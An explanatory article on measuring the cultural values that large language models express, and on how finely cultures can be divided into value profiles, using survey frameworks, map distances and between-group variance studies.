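# How many value profiles AI language models would need to serve different cultures, and how finely those cultures can be divided

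## What is a cultural target, and why does the number of targets matter?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a passage. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet. At this stage it imitates all sorts of writers, religious and irreligious, polite and rude, and makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore add a second stage, called preference training. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward function, a learned score for how good a response is, and then trains the model further to favor responses that score high. Some developers have another model make some of the comparisons according to written principles, so the results depend heavily on who wrote the principles.

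Suppose a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who argues with his grandfather. One answer starts from respect for elders, the other from the child's right to be heard. If six raters in ten prefer the second, an ordinary reward function scores it higher, and training pushes the model to give that answer most of the time to every parent who asks, so the preference of the other four raters has little effect. Sorensen and colleagues argued more generally in 2024 that standard training of this kind may narrow the range of views a model expresses, a point that *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) takes up.

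A model is released with one set of leanings, so anyone who wants a different set needs a way to describe it. A *value profile* is a description of what a person or group holds important, usually given as scores on survey questions or the share of people who gave each answer. A *cultural target* is the value profile of a named group, such as Jordanians, that a developer trains or instructs a model to match. A *value-variant model* is a version of a model that behaves according to one value profile. A developer can make one by changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), attaching a small add-on module, or writing an instruction.

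### From survey answers to coordinates

For most groups, the value profile comes from a survey. The World Values Survey, an academic project that has run in waves since the 1980s, asks national samples, typically of one to three thousand adults, the same questions about religion, family, politics and trust. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the survey covers 120 countries and territories with over 90 percent of the world's population. A related project, the European Values Study, asks many of the same questions in Europe, and researchers often merge the two as the Integrated Values Surveys. The separate European Social Survey has run about every two years since 2002 and includes a short questionnaire on personal values.

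A survey like this yields a couple of hundred numbers per country, too many to compare at a glance. Researchers mostly use one of three frameworks to summarize them.

The oldest is the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who began by comparing the answers of IBM employees in different countries. His Values Survey Module now uses 24 questions to measure six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal), individualism, masculinity (roughly, favoring competition over care), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation, and indulgence over restraint. One question asks how important it is, in an ideal job, to have a boss one can respect. A dimension's score is a weighted sum of average answers, so it describes a country rather than any one person in it.

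Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, began with the values of individuals. His theory arranges ten basic values, including security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, achievement and self-direction, in a circle where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. The European Social Survey measures these values with 21 short portraits of people. For example, respondents read about someone who believes people should do as they are told, then rate how similar that person is to themselves. Researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores because they want to know which values a person ranks above others. The scores can describe one person or, when averaged, a group of any size.

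Most studies that compare language models with countries use a third framework, the cultural map of the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) up to secular-rational values. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, trust and a say in public decisions. A country's position depends on ten survey items: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality, the justifiability of abortion, national pride, an index of political priorities, and an "autonomy index" of whether people want children to learn independence and determination rather than obedience and religious faith.

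### Placing a model on the map

The procedure of Tao and colleagues has become the template, and it is simple enough to follow by hand.

1. Standardise the survey answers: from each answer subtract the average for that question and divide by the standard deviation. In the data of Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, who use a close variant of the method, the importance of God averages 7.67 on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 3.06. An answer of 5 becomes (5 − 7.67) / 3.06, or about −0.87.
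2. Run a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of the ten answers along which respondents differ most. Keep the first two and rotate them so that each depends mainly on a few questions. These are the axes.
3. Stretch the two components to the published scale of the map: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01. Average the respondents of each country within a survey year, then average the years.
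4. Put the same ten questions to the model, with the instruction to answer as "an average human being" and to give only the score or option. Repeat with other wordings ("a typical person", "a world citizen"), ten in all.
5. Standardise the model's answers with the *survey's* averages and standard deviations, apply the survey's weights and the same stretching, and average over the ten wordings. The model now has a position (x, y).
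6. Compute the straight-line distance to a country: d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²). A model at (3, 0.5) and an invented country at (−1, −1) lie √(4² + 1.5²), or about 4.3 map units, apart.

The two axes capture 39 percent of the variation in individual answers, so a good deal of what respondents said never reaches the map.

Tao and colleagues first released their paper in 2023. The final version of 2024 covers five OpenAI models that came out between May 2020 and May 2024, and compares them with 107 countries and territories. It is now a historical result, but a clear one. All five models landed near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. For the four that answered all ten wordings, the distances were these:

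| Model | Nearest country | Farthest country | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden, 0.24 | Jordan, 5.14 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia, 0.86 | Jordan, 4.19 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands, 0.21 | Jordan, 4.34 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland, 0.20 | Jordan, 4.10 | 2.42 |

The fifth model, GPT-3, answered only one wording and averaged 2.39. The models differed mainly on the traditional–secular axis, and all of them leaned towards self-expression on the other axis.

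Later tests still show the lean towards self-expression. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the procedure on twelve models, mostly small or older ones but also Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model they could place fell on the self-expression side. Daryani and colleagues told four 2026 models which country to describe. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus still placed countries slightly further towards self-expression than the surveys do, but Gemini 3.6 Flash did not.

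*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found something similar in everyday advice. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or an ageing parent, for users from ten countries. On a five-point scale, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers would predict. The gap for Nigeria was 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the survey answers would predict, because the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese people report being. Two other language models scored the advice and agreed only moderately, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the gaps.

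The cause of the lean is less certain. Tao and colleagues suggest English prompts, unbalanced training text and the values of American developers, and they suspect that human raters pushed GPT-3.5-turbo towards the secular end. The developers' nationality now looks like a weak explanation. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two moral questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Both groups of models answered more like the Americans. On the World Values Survey items, a model's country of origin had an effect about a tenth the size of the overall tilt towards American respondents. However, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, matches Chinese values on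 all of Hofstede's dimensions, while DeepSeek's model does not.

These coordinates are only approximate, though. Nguyen and Ahmad kept the ten questions fixed and changed only the tone of the instruction, from neutral to friendly or combative. Mistral-7B moved 2.4 map units, about as far as GPT-4o lay from the average country in the earlier study, while another model hardly moved. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the noise from rewording and random sampling exceeded the spread between models. Two models have no position on the map because they refused to answer some questions on abortion, homosexuality or national pride.

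A model's answers can also fall close to a country's by accident. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from 2023 and 2024 to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 20 countries. The models gave middling answers for nearly every country, and India seemed well matched only because its real scores are close to the global average. Once the researchers corrected for this, the United States was the best match by a wide margin. The general direction in which models lean has been consistent across surveys, methods and model generations, but there is much less evidence for a claim that some model "is" Dutch rather than Finnish.

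### Why "how many?" has no answer yet

If one set of leanings suits Finland but not Jordan, adding more sets seems the natural remedy. The journalist Nathan Gardels argues for this in his essay *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, holding that conceptions of the good life are too diverse for any universal model. He starts with whole civilisations (the Judeo-Christian West, China, the Islamic world) but then turns to France and the United States, whose values differ "in subtle but important ways", in the words of the French AI entrepreneur Arthur Mensch. His argument therefore leaves open whether three models are needed or two hundred.

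The number of value profiles needed depends on three decisions. The first is the *grain*, the size of the unit that gets its own cultural target, from a world region down to a single person. The second is the *tolerance*, the largest acceptable mismatch between a person's values and the nearest available profile. The third is what counts as a separate model.

The survey question about children shows how the first two interact. World Values Survey interviewers now show a list of eleven qualities that children can learn at home, such as good manners, imagination, hard work and obedience, and ask respondents to name up to five as especially important. In the pooled data of Daryani and colleagues, 38 percent named obedience. Now imagine a country where 40 percent do. Its capital holds a fifth of the population, and there the share is 24 percent; in the rest of the country it is 44. In one flat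 in the capital live a grandmother who names obedience and two parents who do not, which makes 33 percent. (All these figures except the 38 are invented.)

With a tolerance of 20 percentage points, the national profile of 40 percent is close enough for the capital, which is 16 points away. With a tolerance of 10, the capital needs its own profile, while the rest of the country can keep the national one. The household in the flat, at 33 percent, is within 10 points of both profiles, so either seems to fit. But the grandmother is at 100 percent and the parents are at 0, so a profile that matches the household average misses each of them by at least 33 points. If each person is a separate target, obedience alone requires two profiles, and the full question allows 1,024 different replies, since a respondent may pick up to five of eleven qualities. The practical benefit of dividing cultures more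 finely therefore depends on how much of the variation lies between groups and how much within them.

On the cultural map, too, the number of models needed depends on how much misfit is tolerated. If a misfit of 4.1 map units is acceptable, GPT-4o alone, unchanged, is enough for every country in the comparison, because no country's average lay farther from it than that. If the limit is half a unit, GPT-4o still serves Finland and the Netherlands but not Jordan. Choosing the limit requires a judgement about how much misfit matters, which the survey data cannot settle, and the choice may well differ between a recipe assistant and a model that advises on marriages.

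The last decision is partly a matter of definition, but it affects how much money is needed. Tao and colleagues also tried cultural prompting, in which the instruction tells the model to answer as a person from a given country. They changed one sentence of the instruction 107 times. Whether they then had one model or 107 depends on what counts as a separate model. If an instruction is enough to make a value-variant model, adding a target takes one line of text. If only separately trained weights count, each target needs its own data and training run, so a planner has much stronger reasons to keep the list short.

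## How much do values differ between countries, and how much within them?

If 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another agree that children should obey without argument, the majorities in the two countries hold opposite views. But if one person is chosen at random from each country, there is a 48 percent chance that they will give the same answer. There is also a 16 percent chance that the person from the stricter country will disagree with the statement while the other person agrees.

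The *between-group share* is the fraction of all variation in answers that is due to differences between group averages. We can calculate it for the two countries by counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0, and measuring variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

1. Across both countries together, half the people agree. Everyone's answer is 0.5 away from that average, so the total variance is 0.5² = 0.25.
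2. The national averages, 0.6 and 0.4, each lie 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01.
3. The between-group share is 0.01 / 0.25, or 4 percent. The remaining 96 percent is disagreement among compatriots.

*Cultural F_ST* is this share computed for many survey questions and averaged. The name comes from population genetics, where F_ST measures how far populations differ in their gene variants. Survey questions take the place of locations in the genome, and answers take the place of variants. Some questions have answers that form no scale, such as what matters most in a job, so the formula compares pairs of people instead of averages:

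F_ST = (H_T − H_W) / H_T

Here H_T is the chance that two random people from the whole population answer differently, and H_W is the same chance for two people from one group. In the example, H_T is 0.5 and H_W is 0.48, which again gives 4 percent.

Many values are scored along a scale, and for these the share of variance between groups is easier to picture as two overlapping bell curves. If two groups have the same size and spread, and their averages differ by d within-group standard deviations, the variance between the groups is d²/4 times the variance within them, and the share is (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4). A share of 20 percent gives d = 1, which is a sizeable gap, but the curves still overlap by about 62 percent, and a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one only 76 percent of the time. The smaller shares in this table come from survey research discussed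 below.

| Between-group share | Gap between averages | Overlap of the curves | Chance that the member of the higher group scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.22 standard deviations | 91% | 56% |
| 7.4% | 0.57 | 78% | 66% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 62% | 76% |

The between-country share of variance limits how much national profiles can improve a model's fit. If a model answers m and a country's average is μ, the average squared misfit between the model and that country's people is (m − μ)² plus the variance within the country. A perfect national profile reduces the first term to zero but does not change the second. Replacing one model at the overall average with a perfect profile for each country therefore cuts the average squared misfit by exactly the between-country share. In the obedience example, the misfit falls from 0.25 to 0.24. The gain is larger where a model starts far from a country's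 average, as GPT-4o did from Jordan's, but much of that gain comes from correcting the model's own lean, and a single better-centred model would achieve part of it.

### What the surveys find

Hofstede acknowledged that country of residence accounted for only 4.2 percent of the variance in the survey answers behind his dimensions. Gerhart and Fang later reanalyzed his data and put the share at 1 to 7 percent, depending on the question. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) cites both figures and pools 558 studies that used Hofstede's questionnaire or a compatible one. It converts their scores for power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance to a common scale, groups them into 32 countries and regions, and compares the variation between and within these groups. It found that 16 to 21 percent of the variation was between countries, which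 leaves roughly 80 percent within them.

That 80 percent measures differences between samples from the same country, and leaves out disagreement among the people in each sample. This is because each data point in the pooled set is the average of a study's whole sample, perhaps a class of students or the managers of a firm. If individual differences were included, the share of variation between countries should fall well below 20 percent, towards the figures from Hofstede's data. However, the way countries were coded inflates the share within countries. For lack of data, the researchers treated the Arab countries as one unit, and did the same for Scandinavia and for the former Soviet republics, so a difference between Norway and Sweden counted as variation within a "country". The respondents also weren't representative of the world's population, as they were 29 years old on average and had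 14 years of education.

Taras and colleagues also tested whether other groupings explained values better than country did. Occupation, in only seven categories, accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, and for more of the variation in individualism than country did. Country accounted for more of the variation in masculinity, 18.5 percent against 12.8 percent for occupation. They suggest that in work-related values a lawyer in Manhattan may resemble a lawyer in Shanghai more than a construction worker a few blocks away. Grouping the samples by economic freedom, corruption or long-term unemployment also worked well, but this is weaker evidence against grouping by country than it looks, because all three are measured country by country. It shows that countries with similar institutions tend to have similar values, and perhaps that a country's values shift as its circumstances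 change. When the researchers used an algorithm to search for clusters, it found no more than eight on any dimension, a result that belongs with the typologies of persons discussed later.

Samples of individuals give a cleaner measure. For *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (working paper 2015, journal version 2017), Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg used the merged World Values Survey and European Values Study, with answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2008. They were mainly interested in ethnic groups, which they identified by language or reported ethnicity, whichever came closer to established classifications. In Zambia, where nearly every respondent is Black, they used the 18 languages spoken at home, and in Venezuela, where everyone reported speaking Castilian, they used race. To avoid hand-picking questions, they kept those on norms, values and attitudes that had been asked in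 at least 50 countries.

Desmet and colleagues found that in the average country, 1.2 percent of the variation in answers was between ethnic groups. When they treated countries as the groups instead, the share was 7.4 percent, about six times as large. India had the highest ethnic share, but even that was below 7.4 percent. The average ethnic share varied little by topic, staying between 1 and 1.7 percent across subjects from religion to work to politics. Desmet and colleagues describe their results as in line with earlier work by Fischer and Schwartz, who compared variation within and across nations using a closely related measure, the intraclass correlation.

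A difference between groups can be real even if it accounts for a tiny share of the variation in values. In a separate analysis, the same researchers tested whether ethnicity helped to predict answers to each question after allowing for age, sex, education and income. It did for 43 percent of questions in the average country, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. But adding ethnicity raised the share of variance explained only slightly, from 2.7 percent to 4.1 percent. Small differences can also have large consequences. Civil conflict was more likely in countries where ethnicity and values overlapped more, although neither ethnic diversity nor diversity of values had much effect alone. The share of variation between groups is therefore a poor guide to how much a group will mind being overlooked.

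Cultural F_ST can also make groups look more alike than they are when a question has many possible answers. Desmet and colleagues illustrate this with a question that has four. If 90 percent of one group choose answer b and 10 percent choose a, while the other group does the reverse, F_ST is 0.64. If instead one group splits evenly between a and b and the other evenly between c and d, a single reply reveals a person's group with certainty, yet F_ST falls to 0.33 because people within each group disagree more with one another. The researchers checked their results with a second index that doesn't have this problem. It ranked countries almost identically, but its value for differences between countries was 0.162, more than twice the F_ST of 0.074, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute size of the differences.

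### Some countries are much closer than others

A worldwide share averages over neighbours and strangers. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, calculated cultural F_ST for one pair of countries at a time, from the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries to the World Values Survey rounds of 2005 to 2014. People in some societies like to choose the ends of a scale and people in others avoid them. To keep such habits from passing for values, the researchers merged "very important" with "rather important", and did the same at the negative end. Only a difference in direction then counts. These are some of the distances:

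| Country | From the United States | From China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

The United States and China are 0.150 apart. Unexpectedly, Singapore is closer to the United States on these questions than Great Britain is, and Japan is closer than Norway.

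Distance from one country is also a poor guide to which other countries belong together. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102), but 0.261 from each other. If an American-leaning model suits both of them badly, they need two different corrections, and a list of countries ranked by their distance from the model would not show that. The same method can compare regions within a country.

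Hofstede's averages can mislead because they leave out how much people within a country differ. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on his individualism dimension and similarly on most of the others, yet Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that Brazilians vary more in their beliefs than Turks do. The F_ST distances reflect this variation because they compare the whole distribution of answers.

The 0.150 for America and China and the 7.4 percent in the previous study don't show that these two countries are twice as far apart as countries in general, because the first figure concerns one pair and the second concerns all countries at once. Muthukrishna and colleagues also print an unusual formula for questions with separate answer options. It divides by the number of groups minus one, which doubles the ordinary result for two equal groups, so the obedience example would come out at 8 percent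 instead of 4. Their illustration, in which two completely opposed populations score exactly 1, follows the ordinary definition. The order of countries should be much the same either way, but the absolute numbers are best compared only with one another.

### Why nations can still be real

*On "Nationology"* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) argues that national culture is more than a stereotype even if over nine-tenths of the variation lies inside countries. (Christian Welzel also co-created the cultural map.) Culture is by definition collective, the paper argues, so judging it by how much individuals differ contradicts the concept. Averaging over many people cancels random noise and individual quirks and leaves a nation's central tendency, an effect the paper calls a "miracle of aggregation". Akaliyski and colleagues compare that tendency to a gravitational field that draws the people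 who grow up in it towards a common orbit, though they accept that other forces, including subcultures, also pull on individuals.

A large survey can reliably detect a difference between countries even when it accounts for little of the variation in people's answers. In the obedience example, a survey of 1,000 people in each country would measure each percentage with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 20-point gap is about nine times the standard error of the difference, far too large to be due to chance, although only 4 percent of the variance is between countries.

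Both sides can also be right because small differences on single questions add up over many questions. Suppose that the between-group share on each question is 5 percent and that scores follow bell curves. The averages of two countries of equal size are then 0.46 standard deviations apart. If you see one person's answer to one question and guess the country whose average is nearer, you will be wrong about 41 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. If you add up the answers to twenty such questions, and answers are independent of one another within each country, the gap between the countries grows twenty times but the spread within each grows only by the square root of twenty. The gap becomes 0.46 × √20, about 2.05 standard deviations, and the guess is wrong only about 15 percent of the time. With a hundred such questions, the error is close to 1 percent.

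Real answers are correlated. A person who attends religious services every week is also more likely to think that God is important, so the second answer adds less information than the first. Many weak clues still combine into a fairly good one, but the error falls more slowly as questions are added. If every pair of answers within a country had a correlation of just 0.1, twenty questions would leave an error of 27 percent instead of 15, and adding more questions of the same kind would never bring it below 23 percent.

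This also means that the between-country share has no single value. Adding up the twenty independent answers gives an index with a between-country share of about 51 percent, if the same country averages higher on every question, although the share for each question is 5 percent. If one researcher reports on single questions and another on a broad index, they could analyse the same respondents and publish figures that differ tenfold.

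Measurement error also distorts the figures. People misread questions or answer in a hurry, and the resulting errors count as variation within countries. If half of the within-country variance were noise, a measured between-country share of 5 percent would correspond to 9.5 percent of the stable differences. Translation and local answering habits can also create false differences between countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites research by Alemán and Woods that doubts whether value scores from the World Values Survey are comparable at all outside advanced post-industrial democracies. It is hard to say which distortion is larger, but neither seems likely to turn a between-country share of 7 percent into a majority.

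Akaliyski and his co-authors have good grounds for treating national cultures as real and measurable, but their argument doesn't provide a good way to guess an individual's values. Even though it may be possible to identify a person's country from twenty answers, knowing the country helps very little in predicting any one of them. A model usually faces this harder task, because it knows or infers where a user lives and must decide how to answer one question about a child or a parent. On the obedience question, knowing the country and going with the local majority would make the model right 60 percent of the time instead of 50.

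### How well a model fits a person

The studies so far compare people with other people, whereas Wightman and colleagues examined how much a person's country matters to how well a language model fits that person. They used 47 questions on values and opinions from the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey, which had 50,116 respondents from 29 European countries and Israel. They put these questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each model every question twenty times in English and took its most frequent reply as its answer. The comparison used only questions that all ten models answered.

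For each question, the distance between the person's answer and the model's is divided by the number of answer options and subtracted from 1. If a respondent chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The person's alignment score with that model is the average over all questions. Average alignment scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model shares anyone's values. Mistral Large, another high scorer, tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from any respondent's answer.

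The researchers then tried to predict each person's alignment score from their country, from 15 social variables (including education, income, occupation, religion and age group), and from both together. They tested the predictions on respondents whose data they had not used for fitting. Country alone explained 7.3 percent of the variance in scores for Mistral Large, 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 percent for the other eight models. The 15 social variables together explained no more than country did. Combining country and the social variables worked much better than using either alone, with the best predictions explaining from 27.8 percent of the variance for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. More than half of the variance still remained unexplained for every model.

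Wightman and colleagues tested whether the country effect merely reflects some countries having more graduates, or more Protestants, than others. They reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up, and the differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294, and for most of the other models the change was smaller. The reweighting could not fully equalize religious denomination, so religion may account for somewhat more than this suggests. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that differences between places are explained by their residents' occupations and incomes, at least in Europe and for fit with these models.

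The widest single gap was also between countries, with the models matching Swedes better than Bulgarians and their average scores differing by 0.09. Among the social variables, the largest gap was 0.05, between Protestants, who were better matched, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The models also matched people who felt financially comfortable better than those who struggled, by 0.04, and people with more education better than those with less. A national profile for Bulgaria would correct the gap between Bulgarians and Swedes, but it would do little for poor people in Sweden.

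The 27.8 percent is the share of variation in people's fit with a model that country explains, not an estimate of how far values differ between countries. Suppose a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, everyone in one country answers 1, and everyone in another answers 5. All the variation in values lies between the countries, but everyone has the same alignment score of 0.6, so country explains none of the variation in fit. Country can also explain more of the variation in fit than in values, because an alignment score averages over more than forty questions, and such averaging magnifies small national differences, as it did in the twenty-question index. The share also depends on the model. It varied almost fourfold between Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6, even though the respondents were the same.

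The choice of questions mattered just as much. When the analysis was repeated with only the 21 portraits that measure Schwartz's basic values, country mattered less for most models. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, it explained much less of the variance, both in absolute terms and relative to the social variables. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, for which country still explained far more than the social variables. The smaller role of country in most models fits Fischer and Schwartz's 2011 argument that values vary much more within countries than between them.

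The full set of questions includes trust in the European Parliament, adoption by same-sex couples and worry about climate change. Wightman and colleagues suspect that answers to such questions reflect a country's political climate and media as well as its people's values. But leaving these questions out would miss some disagreements, since two people can agree that tradition or equality is important and still want opposite laws. A developer who sets cultural targets therefore has to decide early whether the model should match people's general priorities or their opinions on public disputes. Wightman and colleagues conclude that nations are not the most important divisions to work on if the aim is to make models fit different groups more evenly on Schwartz's values.

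## Do regions, cities and neighbourhoods have values of their own?

If most disagreement lies within countries, dividing them into smaller units might capture some of it. Regions are the obvious place to start, because many surveys record where in the country each respondent lives. But an administrative region need not have values of its own. Its people may think much as their compatriots do, or they may disagree among themselves as much as people across the whole country do.

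### Do regions regroup into nations?

Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, took World Values Survey answers from 299 regions of 28 countries in East and Southeast Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the English-speaking world, and let an algorithm sort the regions by similarity. If national culture matters, they reasoned, the regions of a country should end up together. The procedure, as van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, describes it, goes roughly like this:

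1. Average each region's answers to 26 questions, for example on what children should learn.
2. Standardise each question across all regions, so that +1 means one standard deviation above the average region.
3. Compare every pair of regions by the correlation between their two rows of 26 scores.
4. Join the two most similar regions into a cluster, then the next most similar pair of regions or clusters, and so on. The similarity of two clusters is the average over all pairs of regions that have one member in each.
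5. Cut the resulting tree into as many clusters as there are countries, and check whether each cluster holds the regions of one country.

The regions mostly regrouped into nations. *Clustering of 316 European Regions*, a later extension of the work, describes this tendency in all four parts of the world. In Africa, 58 of 64 regions in seven countries grouped with the other regions of their nation. The exceptions were three of Burkina Faso's 13 regions and three of Zambia's nine.

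Regions that cluster together can still differ in their values. Suppose 30, 35 and 40 percent of people in three regions of one country value obedience in children, and 55, 60 and 65 percent in three regions of another. Sorting the regions by similarity would group them by country, yet regions of the same country would still differ by up to ten points. Correlation also doesn't measure how strong a leaning is. If one region scores +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4 on three questions and another scores +0.6, −0.3 and +1.2, they correlate perfectly, even though the second is three times as far from the average. Two regions in the same cluster can therefore need different value profiles if the tolerance is strict.

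Minkov and Hofstede chose their 26 questions by trial and error. When regions of two countries fell into one cluster, they looked further down the tree for smaller clusters that matched nations, which makes a national result easier to obtain.

The European extension, *Clustering of 316 European Regions on Measures of Values* (2013), added a useful comparison with randomly assembled groups of compatriots. Since these groups have no geographic basis, if they cluster by nation, that shows only that national averages differ by more than the sampling noise. To show that regions have values of their own, one would need to find that real regions fall outside their nation's cluster more often than random groups of the same size do.

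### Peoples and borders in Africa

Administrative regions may be the wrong unit for this test. Van Pinxteren points out that governments drew them in very different ways. Minkov and Hofstede used 12 regions for Rwanda, which is small and homogeneous, and five for Ethiopia, which is large and diverse. If two peoples are spread evenly across two regions, both regions will show the national average, however much the two peoples' values differ.

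He therefore repeated the analysis with ethnolinguistic groups, which he identified mostly from the ethnic community or home language that respondents reported. His data came from the 2014–2015 round of the Afrobarometer, a survey of political attitudes in African countries. In 26 sub-Saharan countries with more than one such group, 126 of 187 groups (67 percent) clustered with others from their own country, compared with 91 percent of regions in the earlier study.

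Countries varied widely around the average. Botswana's nine groups formed a cluster of their own, as did Liberia's 12. Uganda's 14 groups were spread over nine clusters, and Zambia's four fell into four different ones. Van Pinxteren concludes that national culture is a usable concept in some African countries but not in others.

The choice of countries does not explain the drop from 91 to 67 percent. The gap was about as large in the five countries that both studies covered, where 87 percent of regions stayed with their nation, compared with 63 percent of ethnolinguistic groups. But the two studies also used different questions. The Afrobarometer has more questions about government than about personal values. Van Pinxteren kept 32 that correlated at least weakly with published scores for national culture, including questions about the president's performance, the direction of the country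 and whether the respondent owned a television. Questions about politics could bias the result either way. People who live under the same government judge the same president, which makes their answers look alike, but a group whose rivals hold power may judge him more harshly.

In van Pinxteren's results, the Ewe of Ghana and Togo fall into different clusters, as do the Yoruba of Nigeria and Benin. The Ghanaian Ewe cluster with the Akan, Dagomba and Ga, while the Togolese Ewe cluster with two other Togolese groups and the Adja and Fon of Benin. This suggests that the state people live in influences their values, though the political questions weaken the evidence, since two Ewe with identical values could still rate their own governments differently. Neither a single "Ewe" target nor a "Ghanaian" one would capture both the differences across the border and whatever the Ewe on both sides still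 share.

### How far apart are the regions of large countries?

Regions can stay in their national cluster and still differ in ways worth knowing about, as Minkov later argued for Russia. In *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?*, Minkov, Sokolov and colleagues (2023) accept that regions may be mere political products. They propose counting regions as meaningful units if a dimension known from comparisons between countries also appears between regions, and if it is associated with the same causes and consequences.

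They applied this test to 18,768 respondents from 60 Russian regions, about 313 per region, using questions from the World Values Survey. They found a dimension running from individualism to collectivism. A region's position on it was related to wealth and latitude, as a country's is, and also to innovation and the quality of government. The researchers consider the test suitable for large countries with varied climates and peoples, but doubt that small, less diverse countries vary enough culturally to justify comparing their regions. Regions may also be useful in Brazil. Van Pinxteren cites 2010 work by Hofstede and colleagues, who found that Brazil's states formed five regional clusters.

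Regions fall in an intelligible order along a dimension, but the order alone does not show how much they differ. Muthukrishna and colleagues measured the size of the differences with cultural F_ST, the share of variation across many questions that lies between groups, for regions with at least 100 respondents. The average regional distance was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. India's figure is about the same as the distance between India and China as whole countries (0.106). A developer who sets a separate target for each member of the European Union but a single one for India is therefore dividing the EU more finely, even though its regional differences are, if anything, slightly smaller than India's.

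The American figure is so low that much of it could be due to chance. By the researchers' published formula, two random samples of 100 people from the same population would differ by about 0.01 on average, and larger samples would differ by less. Chance cannot explain the figures for India or China, though translation may explain a little of India's, because interviewers there work in several languages.

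America's uniformity may also depend on the size of the regions compared. Joseph Henrich, one of Muthukrishna's co-authors, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he was studying differences among US counties and that there was "lots of interesting variation". Large regions each mix cities, suburbs and farmland, so their averages can be nearly the same even if their counties differ a good deal.

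### Do cities change people, or attract certain people?

Suppose that 70 percent of graduates and 40 percent of non-graduates support some liberal policy, wherever they live. Graduates make up 60 percent of a city and 20 percent of the countryside around it. Support is then 58 percent in the city (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40) and 46 percent in the countryside (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40). This 12-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the share of graduates, which researchers call a compositional effect. If living in the city changes residents' views, they call that a contextual effect.

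The distinction matters for choosing cultural targets. In this example, a graduate's address adds no information about their values, so one profile for graduates would serve as well as separate profiles for city and countryside. If there were a contextual effect, the address would still be informative.

*Progressive cities* (Luca, Terrero-Davila and colleagues, 2023) compared the views of urban and rural residents in 66 countries on immigration, women's rights and family life. City residents were markedly more progressive, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for measurable differences between the two populations. They take this as a sign that cities help to spread such values. However, the pattern held only at higher levels of economic development, so a separate "urban" profile for every country would draw a distinction that many poorer countries lack.

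A gap that remains after such controls can still be due to who chooses to live in cities, because surveys do not record every difference between people who move there and people who stay away. Maxwell (2020) notes that highly educated professionals in Europe tend to be cosmopolitan wherever they live, and that their concentration in large cities makes urban attitudes to immigration more positive. Researchers still disagree about whether people also choose places that match their politics.

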